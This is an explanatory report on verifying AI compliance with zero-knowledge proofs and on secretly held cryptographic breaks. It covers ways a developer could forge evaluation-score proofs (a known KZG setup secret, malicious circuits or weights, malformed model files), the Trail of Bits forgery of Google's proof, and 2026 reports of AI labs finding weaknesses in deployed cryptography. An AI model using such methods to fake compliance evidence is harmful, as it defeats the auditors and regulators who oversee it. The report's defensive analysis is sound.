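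More speculatively, the developer might be able to cheat through the weights alone. An auditor might fix the circuit for a standard type of model and let the developer supply the weights as a secret input. This setup resembles the one in attacks on fixed circuits that run a program supplied by the prover, since weights act somewhat like a program and a large enough neural network can in principle compute a hash function. However, the layers of a language model restrict how information flows, and the weights would also have to reproduce the arithmetic of the commitment scheme. Whether an attack could meet these conditions is an open question.

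| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A prover that chooses the circuit can prove a false statement in a standard GKR-based protocol | Khovratovich and colleagues give a full proof and an explicit construction |
| Some fixed circuits that run a program supplied by the prover are unsafe | Khovratovich and colleagues give proof sketches, with very deep circuits or extra assumptions |
| A developer that compiles its own test circuit could forge a score | Inference from the attack on equivalent circuits; no demonstration |
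| A developer could forge a score in an approved circuit by choosing special weights | Speculation based on the attacks on fixed circuits; no known method |

The most direct precaution is for the auditor to compile the circuit from a public description of the model's architecture, using software the developer does not control. The auditor can then check that the circuit's digest matches the one in the proof. If the software also generates equations from a program, it should hash those equations, as Fenzi recommends.

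This is harder if the developer wants to keep the architecture secret. The auditor could provide a general circuit that takes the description of any of many architectures as secret input. But the more general the circuit is, the more it resembles the programmable circuits used in the attacks on fixed circuits. If the developer disclosed its architecture and kept only the weights secret, the auditor would have a much simpler circuit to approve.

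## What else would let a false compliance proof pass?

Even if nobody can predict the challenges, a developer could get a false proof accepted by breaking the proof system's commitment scheme. It could also exploit a circuit or program that does not check what the regulator thinks it checks.

Different proof systems are vulnerable to different mathematical discoveries that would help a cheater. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (2026), an article on the quantum threat to these systems, distinguishes systems that rely on elliptic curves from those that rely mainly on hash functions.

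| Type of proof system | Examples | What soundness depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve pairings with a one-time setup | Groth16; PLONK with KZG commitments | Discrete logarithms |
| Elliptic curves without a secret setup | Halo 2, Bulletproofs | Discrete logarithms |
| Hash functions and error-correcting codes | STARKs, Plonky2, Binius | Collision resistance and properties of the codes |

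### Recovering a setup secret

An elliptic curve is a set of points that a computer can combine. Combining a fixed point g with itself x times gives a new point, written g^x. Computing g^x is fast, but finding x from g and g^x takes about 2^128 steps on a typical 256-bit curve. Finding x is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the ECDSA signatures on attestation reports also depend on it being hard.

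KZG, which Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010, is a scheme for the polynomial commitments described earlier. The committed polynomial f might encode a model's weights. Beforehand, someone picks a secret number τ, publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, and deletes τ. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The prover combines the published points to get its commitment, g^f(τ), without learning τ.
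2. To prove that f(z) = y, it divides f(X) − y by X − z. The division leaves no remainder only if the claim is true. The prover sends g^q(τ), where q is the quotient.
3. The verifier uses a pairing, an operation that can multiply two hidden exponents, to check that f(τ) − y = q(τ)·(τ − z).

A cheater who knows τ can choose a false value y′, compute the number w = (f(τ) − y′)/(τ − z) instead of a quotient polynomial, and send g^w.

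For example, take exponents modulo 101, with τ = 10 and f(X) = X² + 3. The true value at z = 4 is 19. The quotient is X + 4, which equals 14 at τ, and the check compares f(10) − 19 = 84 with 14·(10 − 4) = 84. To claim 20 instead, the cheater needs a w with 6w = 83, which gives w = 98. The verifier accepts, although f(4) is not 20.

Large projects create τ in a ceremony where many people each contribute a random number. Nobody knows τ as long as at least one participant deletes their number. But anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover τ from g and g^τ, even if every participant was honest. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an on-setup attack. An attacker would need a quantum computer only once and could then forge proofs on an ordinary computer. A fast mathematical method for computing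 discrete logarithms on ordinary computers would also let an attacker forge proofs.

One setup secret is enough to produce any number of false proofs, whereas a cheater who wants to impersonate 10,000 chips has to recover 10,000 keys. Even a $10 million attack to recover the setup secret could therefore be worthwhile.

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, has its own setup secrets. A proof consists of three points, which the verifier combines with the public inputs in one equation. Anyone who knows the secrets can choose two of the points freely and solve the equation for the third, without having a model.

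Halo 2 and Bulletproofs are vulnerable to the same discovery, even though they have no setup secret to recover. They use commitments of the form g^m·h^r, where m is the content and r is random. Someone who finds the number s for which h = g^s can open a commitment as any other content m′ with r′ = r + (m − m′)/s.

Mathematicians have already weakened some pairing-based systems. A pairing lets an attacker move the discrete logarithm problem from the curve to a different kind of number system, where there are faster methods for solving it. Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu improved those methods in 2016, and later estimates put the security of BN254, a popular curve, at around 100 bits, down from 128.

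### Error-correcting codes in hash-based proofs

A hash-based system replaces these commitments with Merkle trees. The prover encodes its data as a table of values of a low-degree polynomial, commits to the table, and opens a few positions that the challenges select. The table is longer than the data, so any two distinct valid tables differ in many places. This encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code. Its rate ρ is the length of the data divided by the length of the table.

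Suppose a cheater's table differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of its positions. Then t random checks miss all the differences with probability at most (1 − δ)^t. With a larger δ, fewer checks give the same security, so the proof is shorter.

A proof usually involves many tables. Checking each one separately would be slow, so the prover merges them with random coefficients, for example as f + r·g, and the verifier tests the result. This is safe only if merging rarely hides errors in the tables. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes the property that designers want, called a proximity gap, which means that either all the combinations are close to valid tables or most are far from any valid table.

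Researchers had proved that Reed–Solomon codes have this property for δ up to 1 − √ρ, but many designers assumed it held almost up to 1 − ρ. At a rate of ρ = 1/2, 100 bits of security requires 200 checks with the proven limit but only 100 with the assumed one.

In November 2025, three papers showed that the assumption fails near the upper limit. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved versions of it underlying FRI, STIR and WHIR, three tests that hash-based proof systems use. Another was *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025), four of whose five authors had helped propose the original conjecture.

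The range between the proven limit and the disproved region is still uncertain. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, settling it is as hard as a long-standing open problem about how many errors a code can tolerate. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) warn that several deployed systems use the optimistic settings. For codes built over small sets of numbers, they found strong attacks that affect settings in practical use.

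How many bits a system loses depends on its settings and on what the verifier assumes. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, suggests as a rough illustration that a system advertised at 100 bits might offer only 80. zkSecurity estimates that moving to the nearest settings nobody has disproved makes proofs at most 2 to 3 per cent larger, which corresponds to a loss of two or three bits in 100. A verifier who trusts only proven results would credit the 100 checks in the example above with 50 bits.

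The difference between 80 and 100 bits matters when the prover is a large AI company. If each forgery attempt took 3,000 operations, 100,000 H100 chips running at the speed Shavit gives would need about 14 months for 2^80 attempts and over a million years for 2^100.

Designers can repair a weakened system by adding checks. Adding enough for proven security roughly doubles the proof's size and the time to verify it, but hardly changes the time to generate it. Changing the hash function would not help, because the weakness is in the error-correcting code. Proofs made with the old settings would remain less secure, so a regulator would have to ask for new ones.

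Other codes may eventually allow short proofs without the doubtful assumption. Goyal and Guruswami proved that Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points have proximity gaps almost up to 1 − ρ. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) does the same for a variant that groups several values together. Most current systems use specially structured points for speed, so these proofs do not cover them. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) claims a small step past the proven limit for structured points, but only with one specially chosen prime.

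The Ethereum Foundation has asked developers to stop relying on the conjectures. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) restates the Foundation's targets, which were 100 bits of proven security by May 2026 and 128 by December.

### How secure is Poseidon?

Hash-based systems also fail if a cheater can find collisions in the hash function, because the cheater can then see the challenges before choosing which version of a table entry to open.

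SHA-256 takes many equations to express in a circuit because it works on individual bits, while most circuits work on numbers modulo a large prime. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the number at tens of thousands per block, compared with hundreds for Poseidon. Poseidon works directly with numbers modulo the prime and raises them to a small power in each round. That simple structure also gives an attacker a compact set of equations to solve.

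In November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation began paying researchers to attack Poseidon. In one type of challenge, they had to find an input to its inner function such that both it and the output had zeros in certain positions. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026), in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*, solved such challenges for versions with fewer rounds.

In April 2026, the foundation received a claim for a $32,000 prize for a partial collision in the full version, where two inputs gave outputs with three matching numbers. This does not necessarily reveal a weakness, because trial and error would find such a match after about 2^47 attempts if each number has 31 bits, as in the version the foundation now concentrates on.

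As of August 2026, according to Ivezic, nobody had published a practical break of a recommended full version of Poseidon. The evidence is less reassuring for Poseidon2, its faster successor. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said in February that researchers had found problems that might require adding rounds or returning to the original. The forum post *Poseidon2b is secure!* defends one variant because the main new attack applies only to larger versions. Its author uses that variant in a product and so has a stake in its security, but is right that a security claim means little without the exact parameters.

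Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm "Poseidon"* describes Poseidon's long-term security as unclear. Khovratovich (2026), who helped design Poseidon, says in *Poseidon Initiative 2026* that public scrutiny takes years.

In August, Justin Drake announced that the foundation would drop Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer and use SHA or BLAKE, two older families of hash functions, mainly because newer proof systems handle ordinary hash functions efficiently. A prototype called Flock can prove 42,100 SHA-256 block computations a second on one processor core. At that speed, proving the hashes of a two-terabyte model would take one core about nine days. Flock's developers do not yet recommend it for real use, but its speed suggests that compliance proofs may soon no longer need a hash function as new as Poseidon.

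### False proofs that reveal nothing

Soundness and secrecy can fail separately. Groth16 keeps the model's weights secret even from someone with unlimited computing power, because an honest proof has the same distribution as one made from the setup secrets without any weights. An attacker who recovers those secrets can therefore forge new proofs but learns nothing about the weights from old ones. For the same reason, an auditor cannot tell a forged proof from an honest one by examining it, so such a break could go unnoticed.

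The cryptocurrency Zcash had this problem in 2026, although the cause was a faulty circuit. Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that hidden payments do not create money. On 29 May, Taylor Hornby, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, found a flaw in the circuit for Orchard, one of Zcash's pools of private funds. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that his attack produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The flaw had existed since May 2022, and because the payments are private, it is impossible to prove cryptographically whether anyone had used it.

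Wilcox and colleagues think earlier counterfeiting was unlikely, because expert reviewers had missed the flaw for years and Hornby had unusually good tools. This suggests that few people could have found the flaw, but a successful counterfeiter would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Zcash responded by opening a new pool and capping withdrawals from the old one at the amount verifiably deposited, but a regulator checking test scores has no comparable total to check them against.

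### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The Orchard circuit lacked a restriction that its designers had intended, so false inputs could satisfy its equations. The same mistake could affect the test-score circuit described earlier, where a failing score of 13 becomes 99, a number too large for five binary digits. If the programmer leaves out the equation b·(b − 1) = 0, which forces each digit to be 0 or 1, the prover can enter 99 as the last "digit" and 0 for the others. The remaining equations still hold, so the failing score passes.

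Errors in ordinary software can have the same effect, as the security firm Trail of Bits showed with a proof from Google. Babbush and colleagues had designed an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve keys. To avoid helping attackers, they kept the circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof for the claim that a circuit with a given SHA-256 hash stayed within stated size limits and correctly added points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs.

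They produced the proof in three steps:

1. A program read the secret circuit and used its contents to generate the test inputs.
2. The program simulated the circuit on each input, counted the resources it used, and stopped with an error if an answer was wrong or a limit was exceeded.
3. SP1, a zkVM, proved that the program had finished without an error, and Groth16 compressed and hid that proof.

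A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have at most a 2^−130 chance of passing all 9,024 tests. That calculation assumes the program simulates and counts correctly.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes giving the same program a malicious circuit. To save proving time, the program did not check that its secret input was well formed. Each operation in the circuit was supposed to have a code from 0 to 17. The program looked up the code in one table to decide which counter to increase, then in another to carry out the operation. With a code outside that range, the first lookup ran past the end of its table and into the second. The program then performed the operation without counting it.

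A second flaw let one qubit serve as both the input and the output of an operation. A Toffoli gate, a resource-intensive quantum operation, flips its target bit if two other bits are both 1. When one qubit filled all three roles, the gate always reset it to 0. A real quantum circuit cannot erase information this way, but the flaw let Trail of Bits build the calculation from ordinary logic.

| | Google's low-qubit proof | Google's low-gate proof | Forged proof |
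|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 | 0 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

The forged proof passed Google's original verification software under the same verification key as the genuine proofs. The malicious circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer. A specialist would have doubted a count of zero, but Trail of Bits could have declared any limit. Google corrected the program and issued new proofs. The flaws did not affect its scientific claims.

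The program could finish without an error on a circuit that broke the rules. SP1 and Groth16 correctly proved that it had finished without an error, so this was not a mathematical break.

A compliance proof could fail in the same way if a developer supplied a malformed model file to an evaluation program that skipped its input checks. Developers have an incentive to skip these checks because each one slows proof generation. Automated testing can find some errors. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports seven new bugs in SP1 and two other zkVMs that made honest proofs fail or programs run incorrectly. But testing a zkVM would not have exposed the flaws in Google's program, which SP1 executed as written. An auditor would also have to test the evaluation program itself with deliberately malformed models.

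## What does the record show about breaks kept secret?

Governments have kept cryptographic breaks secret for anywhere from about two years to four decades. Some became public when participants published their memories or an insider leaked documents. In other cases, outsiders rediscovered the method or caught it in use. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but the companies did not name the algorithms.

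| Case | Who held the secret | Secret from | Public from | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann telegram | Britain | 1917 | 1920s | Memoirs and histories |
| Enigma | Poland, then also Britain and France | 1932 | 1973–74 | Books by French and British officers |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 1990 | Academics rediscovered it |
| Dual EC generator | The NSA, according to leaked documents | 2006 | 2013 | Edward Snowden's leak |
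| Flame's MD5 collision | The makers of Flame | 2010 or earlier | 2012 | Researchers analysed a forged certificate |

These are only the secrets that came out, so they cannot show how long a typical one lasts.

### The Zimmermann telegram and Enigma

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, sent a coded telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. British naval codebreakers could read it. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes Britain's dilemma. If Britain revealed the telegram, Germany might change its codes, and the Americans would learn that Britain was tapping diplomatic traffic into their country. If it kept quiet, it might lose its chance to bring the United States into the war.

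The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico in a different code. Britain obtained a copy of that version in Mexico City, which made the disclosure look like a leak from the telegraph company there. Zimmermann publicly confirmed that the telegram was genuine, and the United States declared war on 6 April. British books published in the 1920s revealed how much German traffic Britain had read during the war. The German navy responded by adopting a cipher machine, Enigma, in 1926.

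Enigma scrambled letters with three rotors and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. With six cables, the plugboard alone had about 100 billion settings. In 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, found a way to ignore the plugboard. German operators began each message by enciphering a three-letter key twice, so the first and fourth letters of the ciphertext stood for the same unknown letter. From a day's messages, Rejewski could see which fourth letter went with each first letter. Following these links from letter to letter produced closed loops. The plugboard changed the letters in the loops but not the loops' lengths, which depended only on the order and positions of the rotors. That left 105,456 rotor settings, few enough for the Poles to catalogue.

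Rejewski also had documents that a German had sold to French intelligence, but the loops were a mathematical break in the sense used here. The Poles shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. Harry Hinsley, a British codebreaker who later wrote the official history of wartime intelligence, estimated that reading Enigma and other German ciphers shortened the war by at least two years.

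British officials hid their break of Enigma by attributing decrypted messages to an invented spy called Boniface. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of the ships, so that the Germans would think it had found the convoy. German naval officers investigated their losses several times and concluded each time that Enigma was secure. The German navy still added a fourth rotor in 1942, which stopped the Allies from reading U-boat messages for about ten months. A routine upgrade can end a secret break even if the other side suspects nothing.

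### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974, its designers had found a powerful way to attack ciphers of this type. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen set of bits, then examines how the encrypted versions differ. Some output differences occur more often than they would in a perfect cipher, where all would be about equally likely. The attacker can use these more frequent differences to test guesses about parts of the key.

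IBM designed the substitution tables in DES to resist differential cryptanalysis. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, already knew of the attack and asked IBM to keep its design principles secret. Don Coppersmith of the IBM team explained in 1994 that publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

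Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method independently in 1990 and called it differential cryptanalysis. Their attack on full DES was impractical because it needed 2^47 chosen messages. They also noticed that even small changes to the tables would have made the cipher much weaker. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the 1980s, had no such protection, and Biham and Shamir could attack versions with up to 31 rounds faster than by trying every key. The NSA could have used the method against foreign ciphers for at least 16 years, although there is no public evidence that it did.

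The secrecy also led outside cryptographers to suspect for years that the unexplained tables contained a back door. The NSA had in fact helped strengthen the cipher against this attack, but it had also pressed for the short 56-bit key that eventually made DES unsafe.

### Dual EC

A random-number generator produces the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make keys and challenges. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual EC, a generator the NSA had designed. Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It uses its secret state s to compute P^s, which gives the next state, and Q^s, which gives the output after 16 bits are dropped.

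Someone who chose the points so that P = Q^d and kept d could predict the generator's output. They would take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for its missing bits, and raise each resulting point to the power d. The correct point gives (Q^s)^d = P^s, the generator's next state, which determines all later output. Anyone else would have to find d by solving a discrete logarithm. Dual EC was therefore a planted weakness that only the holder of d could use, rather than a discovery about elliptic curves.

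In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants in Dual EC, a random number generator, could know a secret number that would let them predict its output. They could not tell whether anyone had that number, and companies went on using the generator. NIST advised against Dual EC in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Later that year, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

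An unknown party also benefited from the weakness in Dual EC, which its designers may have meant only for the NSA. Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, used Dual EC with its own value of Q. In 2012, an intruder altered Juniper's source code to replace that value with another, and whoever knew the matching d could decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015, so the access lasted more than three years.

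### Flame

Flame was espionage software that infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Security companies announced its discovery in May 2012. It spread partly by impersonating Windows Update, and to do that it needed a certificate that Windows would accept as Microsoft's.

A Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates using MD5, eight years after the first practical collision. A restriction in its certificates would have stopped newer versions of Windows from accepting them for software updates. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one that the service would sign and one without the restriction, and copied the signature from the first to the second. The makers had to predict the serial number the service would assign, which included a count of milliseconds, so they probably needed many attempts.

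The legitimate certificate never became public, but Marc Stevens, who had worked on the published MD5 attacks, could reconstruct its colliding blocks from the forged one. His technique works because such blocks differ in characteristic ways. He found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the chosen-prefix collision attack. In 2015, Stevens and Max Fillinger reconstructed most of the attack method. The programs that check files for manufactured SHA-1 collisions are based on the same technique.

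The forged certificate dated from February 2010, so the secret had lasted at least two years. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. Flame's makers were only fairly slightly ahead of the public, since researchers had published another chosen-prefix attack on MD5 in 2007. The makers mostly exploited Microsoft's failure to stop using a broken algorithm.

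None of the five cases involves the secret break of a public algorithm that outside experts still trusted. German officials kept their codes from outside scrutiny, DES resisted the secret attack, Dual EC came under suspicion within about a year, and MD5 was already broken. The cases are good evidence that governments can keep a break secret for years and conceal its use, but weak evidence that anyone has secretly broken RSA or elliptic curves.

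### Events from October to 2 December 2026

In October, Birch remarked that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers by its models included none on cryptography. He asked why anyone who could break an important protocol would tell the public.

In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi gives a timeline of what followed. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper, posted a hash of its title. Someone had worked out the title by 7:10 the next morning. Hoskinson had left out the random string that would have kept it hidden, so anyone could hash likely titles and compare the results.

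On 30 November, the day Anthropic published its lattice papers, The Information reported on an internal message from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to the Free Press Journal, Chen told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could break encryption, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Lattice cryptography was among the areas he named. Other reports said OpenAI had restricted its work on breaking encryption to staff who needed to know about it. The Information's reporter clarified that this work had not stopped altogether. OpenAI has neither confirmed the report nor released the message.

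Two official warnings followed on 2 December. In one, the NSA urged organisations that run the government's most sensitive networks, and their suppliers, to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. The agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

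The other was a statement that the NSA issued jointly with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It used "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The agencies wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

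Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a statement the same day that supported a faster transition but gave no technical details. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

At first, outsiders could not tell which discoveries the agencies meant. Infosecurity Magazine linked the NSA's advisory to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more cautious, noting that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice-based standards.

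### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled the question three days later in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and its 2 December announcement referred to these findings, not to the lattice papers.

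| Question | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| What kind of weakness? | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed |
| Which algorithms? | Withheld, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| How dangerous are they? | No immediate threat to the public; no figures for cost or speed |
| When did the models find them? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
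| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not stated |
| Who knows the details? | The US government and an unspecified number of company staff |

The companies also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, instead of several years from now, and finish the critical ones sooner. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

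The early migration suggests they take the weaknesses seriously, but no outsider has been able to check the findings. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's published assessment covers only the lattice papers.

The assurances about immediate danger also do not rule out an attack that costs $10 million per key, which could still be worthwhile against a chip manufacturer's root key or a proof system's setup secret. The companies have not said whether their findings make such an attack possible.

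### Guesses about the affected algorithms

Most outside speculation concerns RSA and elliptic curves. According to The Block, the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter suggested two explanations after the NSA's advisory. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the NSA was worried about the lattice results. The joint statement has since ruled out the lattice papers as the discoveries in question but does not confirm Carter's other guess.

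That guess fits the official advice. Post-quantum standards replace public-key algorithms such as RSA and ECDSA, so moving to them would not fix a weakness in AES. A serious break of SHA-256 is also less likely, because the companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected. One of NIST's standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions and has a version that uses SHA-256. A practical preimage attack on SHA-256 would endanger that version. A collision attack might not, because SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance.

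Some evidence points to elliptic curves. According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced the day after the official warnings that they would move away from P-256. Intel and others use this common elliptic curve for attestation signatures. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators to remove several methods that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies, a description that would fit 256-bit curves. But these methods already lacked approval for national security systems, and the guidance does not describe any of them as weakened. The browser makers may have been responding only to the general warning.

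Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought a rumour about AI cracking 2,048-bit RSA had prompted the advisory, but he offered no evidence for the rumour. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. That would be odd advice if someone had found a factoring method that could break keys of that length too, but it would be consistent with a smaller improvement that threatened only shorter keys.

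At least one claim was a hoax. On 4 December, Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, said there was a proof that P = BQP. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. OpenAI's Chen denied the claim.

### Time for defenders and the risk of rediscovery

Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the vendor privately and wait about 90 days before publishing it. The Free Press Journal gives the usual reason, which is that a bank needs time to test a repair with its payment processors before attackers learn of the flaw.

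Replacing a broken algorithm takes far longer. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect their own effort to take until mid-2027, and they describe that effort as aggressive. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order of June 2026 gives the most important US systems until 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until 2031 to change their signatures. The secret would have to last more than four years to protect everyone who follows that timetable.

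A break may not stay secret as long as differential cryptanalysis, which went unpublished for 16 years. Outside researchers have sometimes caught up much faster. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised a method equivalent to RSA in 1973. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977 and published it, 20 years before GCHQ revealed Cocks's work.

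AI could further shorten the time a break stays secret. If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weakness, rediscovery took months at most. If they found different ones, there may be more for others to find. Either way, there is little reason to expect a break to stay secret for several years. The Free Press Journal points out that OpenAI has released models that outsiders can run on their own computers, and a researcher who finds a weakness with one of them may publish it immediately.

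The announcement may help competitors. Mythos Preview found its attack on weakened AES only after a researcher urged it to keep looking. Other groups now have more reason to persist, because they know that deployed cryptography has weaknesses and that an AI model can find them. An attacker might also skip the search and steal the method from a laboratory. CBS News notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking.

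### Should laboratories stop looking?

Chen reportedly told staff not to pose such problems to the models at all, which goes further than delaying publication. The NSA may have wanted a similar restriction at both companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times, cites a New York Times report that the agency asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP, and the companies' statement suggests they are still running tests.

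Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of the GKR protocol, argues against such a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She distinguishes being careful about when to publish a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She supports confidential reporting of weaknesses in deployed systems. But she thinks cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attempted attacks, and she sees no reason to believe that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical ideas. If legitimate researchers slow down, adversaries may find the same weaknesses first.

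Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's argument in defence of their testing. It is a good reason to look for weaknesses if defenders act on what the laboratories find. It supports indefinite secrecy less well, because the open scrutiny she values requires other cryptographers to see the results eventually. She also has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data.

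A laboratory that stops looking for breaks avoids creating a dangerous secret that someone could steal, but it learns less about what its model could do for an attacker after release. If a company plans to release the model anyway, testing seems the better choice, as long as the company can protect the results.

### Does partial disclosure cause needless alarm?

Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, said that Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the lattice results secret for weeks had caused unnecessary panic. The main attack was far too slow to use, so in his view withholding it protected nothing. Thezvi replies that critics were blaming Anthropic for other people's coverage and were wrong to conclude from one harmless result that nothing else was going on.

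Glazer's complaint is persuasive about the lattice papers, because publishing them sooner would have endangered nobody and would have ended the rumours. It is harder to apply to the findings of 5 December, since the companies and the government evidently believe that publishing those methods could help attackers.

The official warnings also caused confusion. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The agencies had told people to hurry without saying which of their systems were at risk. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios on the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

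Vague warnings also leave outsiders to guess at motives. The NSA's silence about DES looked much the same as its silence about Dual EC. Cryptographers suspected the agency of hiding a weakness in DES, but it was keeping a defence secret. A similar suspicion about Dual EC proved well founded.

The companies could reduce this uncertainty without explaining their attacks. They could publish a cryptographic commitment to a description of their findings now and open it once the affected systems have changed, so that everyone could check what they knew in 2026. A zero-knowledge proof could show today that an attack stays within a stated limit on computing resources. Google tried this with its secret quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves, but Trail of Bits then forged a proof of a better circuit. Such a proof would have to name the algorithm under attack, which the companies have so far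 chosen not to do.

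## How would a secretly held break change the verification of an AI treaty?

A state that secretly knew how to break a treaty's cryptography could violate the treaty and still pass every check that relied on that cryptography. Suspicion could also weaken a treaty when no such break exists, because no government can prove to a rival that it doesn't know of one.

### What could the holder do?

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs and check each other through signed chip reports, hashed logs, compliance proofs and encrypted transfers to a shared inspection cluster. A government with a secret break could pass off its own false declarations as true, fabricate evidence against its rival, or read the rival's confidential inspection data.

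| Use | What the break must defeat | Traces | Risk to the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off false declarations | Signatures, collision resistance or the soundness of proofs | Usually none, though colliding files may contain telltale patterns | Low unless other evidence exposes the cheating |
| Fabricating evidence against a rival | The rival's signatures, or second-preimage resistance to match its logged hashes | The rival knows that it did not produce the evidence | High |
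| Reading inspection data | Encryption or the exchange of encryption keys | None | Low unless the reader acts on what it learns |

A government that makes false declarations about its own chips controls what the verifier sees. If it uses the break to compute a private key, the signatures it forges will look genuine. Colliding files are riskier to use because they can reveal the attack. Marc Stevens recognised the collision attack behind the Flame malware from a single forged certificate. If a whistleblower later exposed a forbidden training run, the verifier would know that the chip reports were false but not how the government had forged them. Stolen keys or a physical attack could also explain the forgery, so the break might stay secret.

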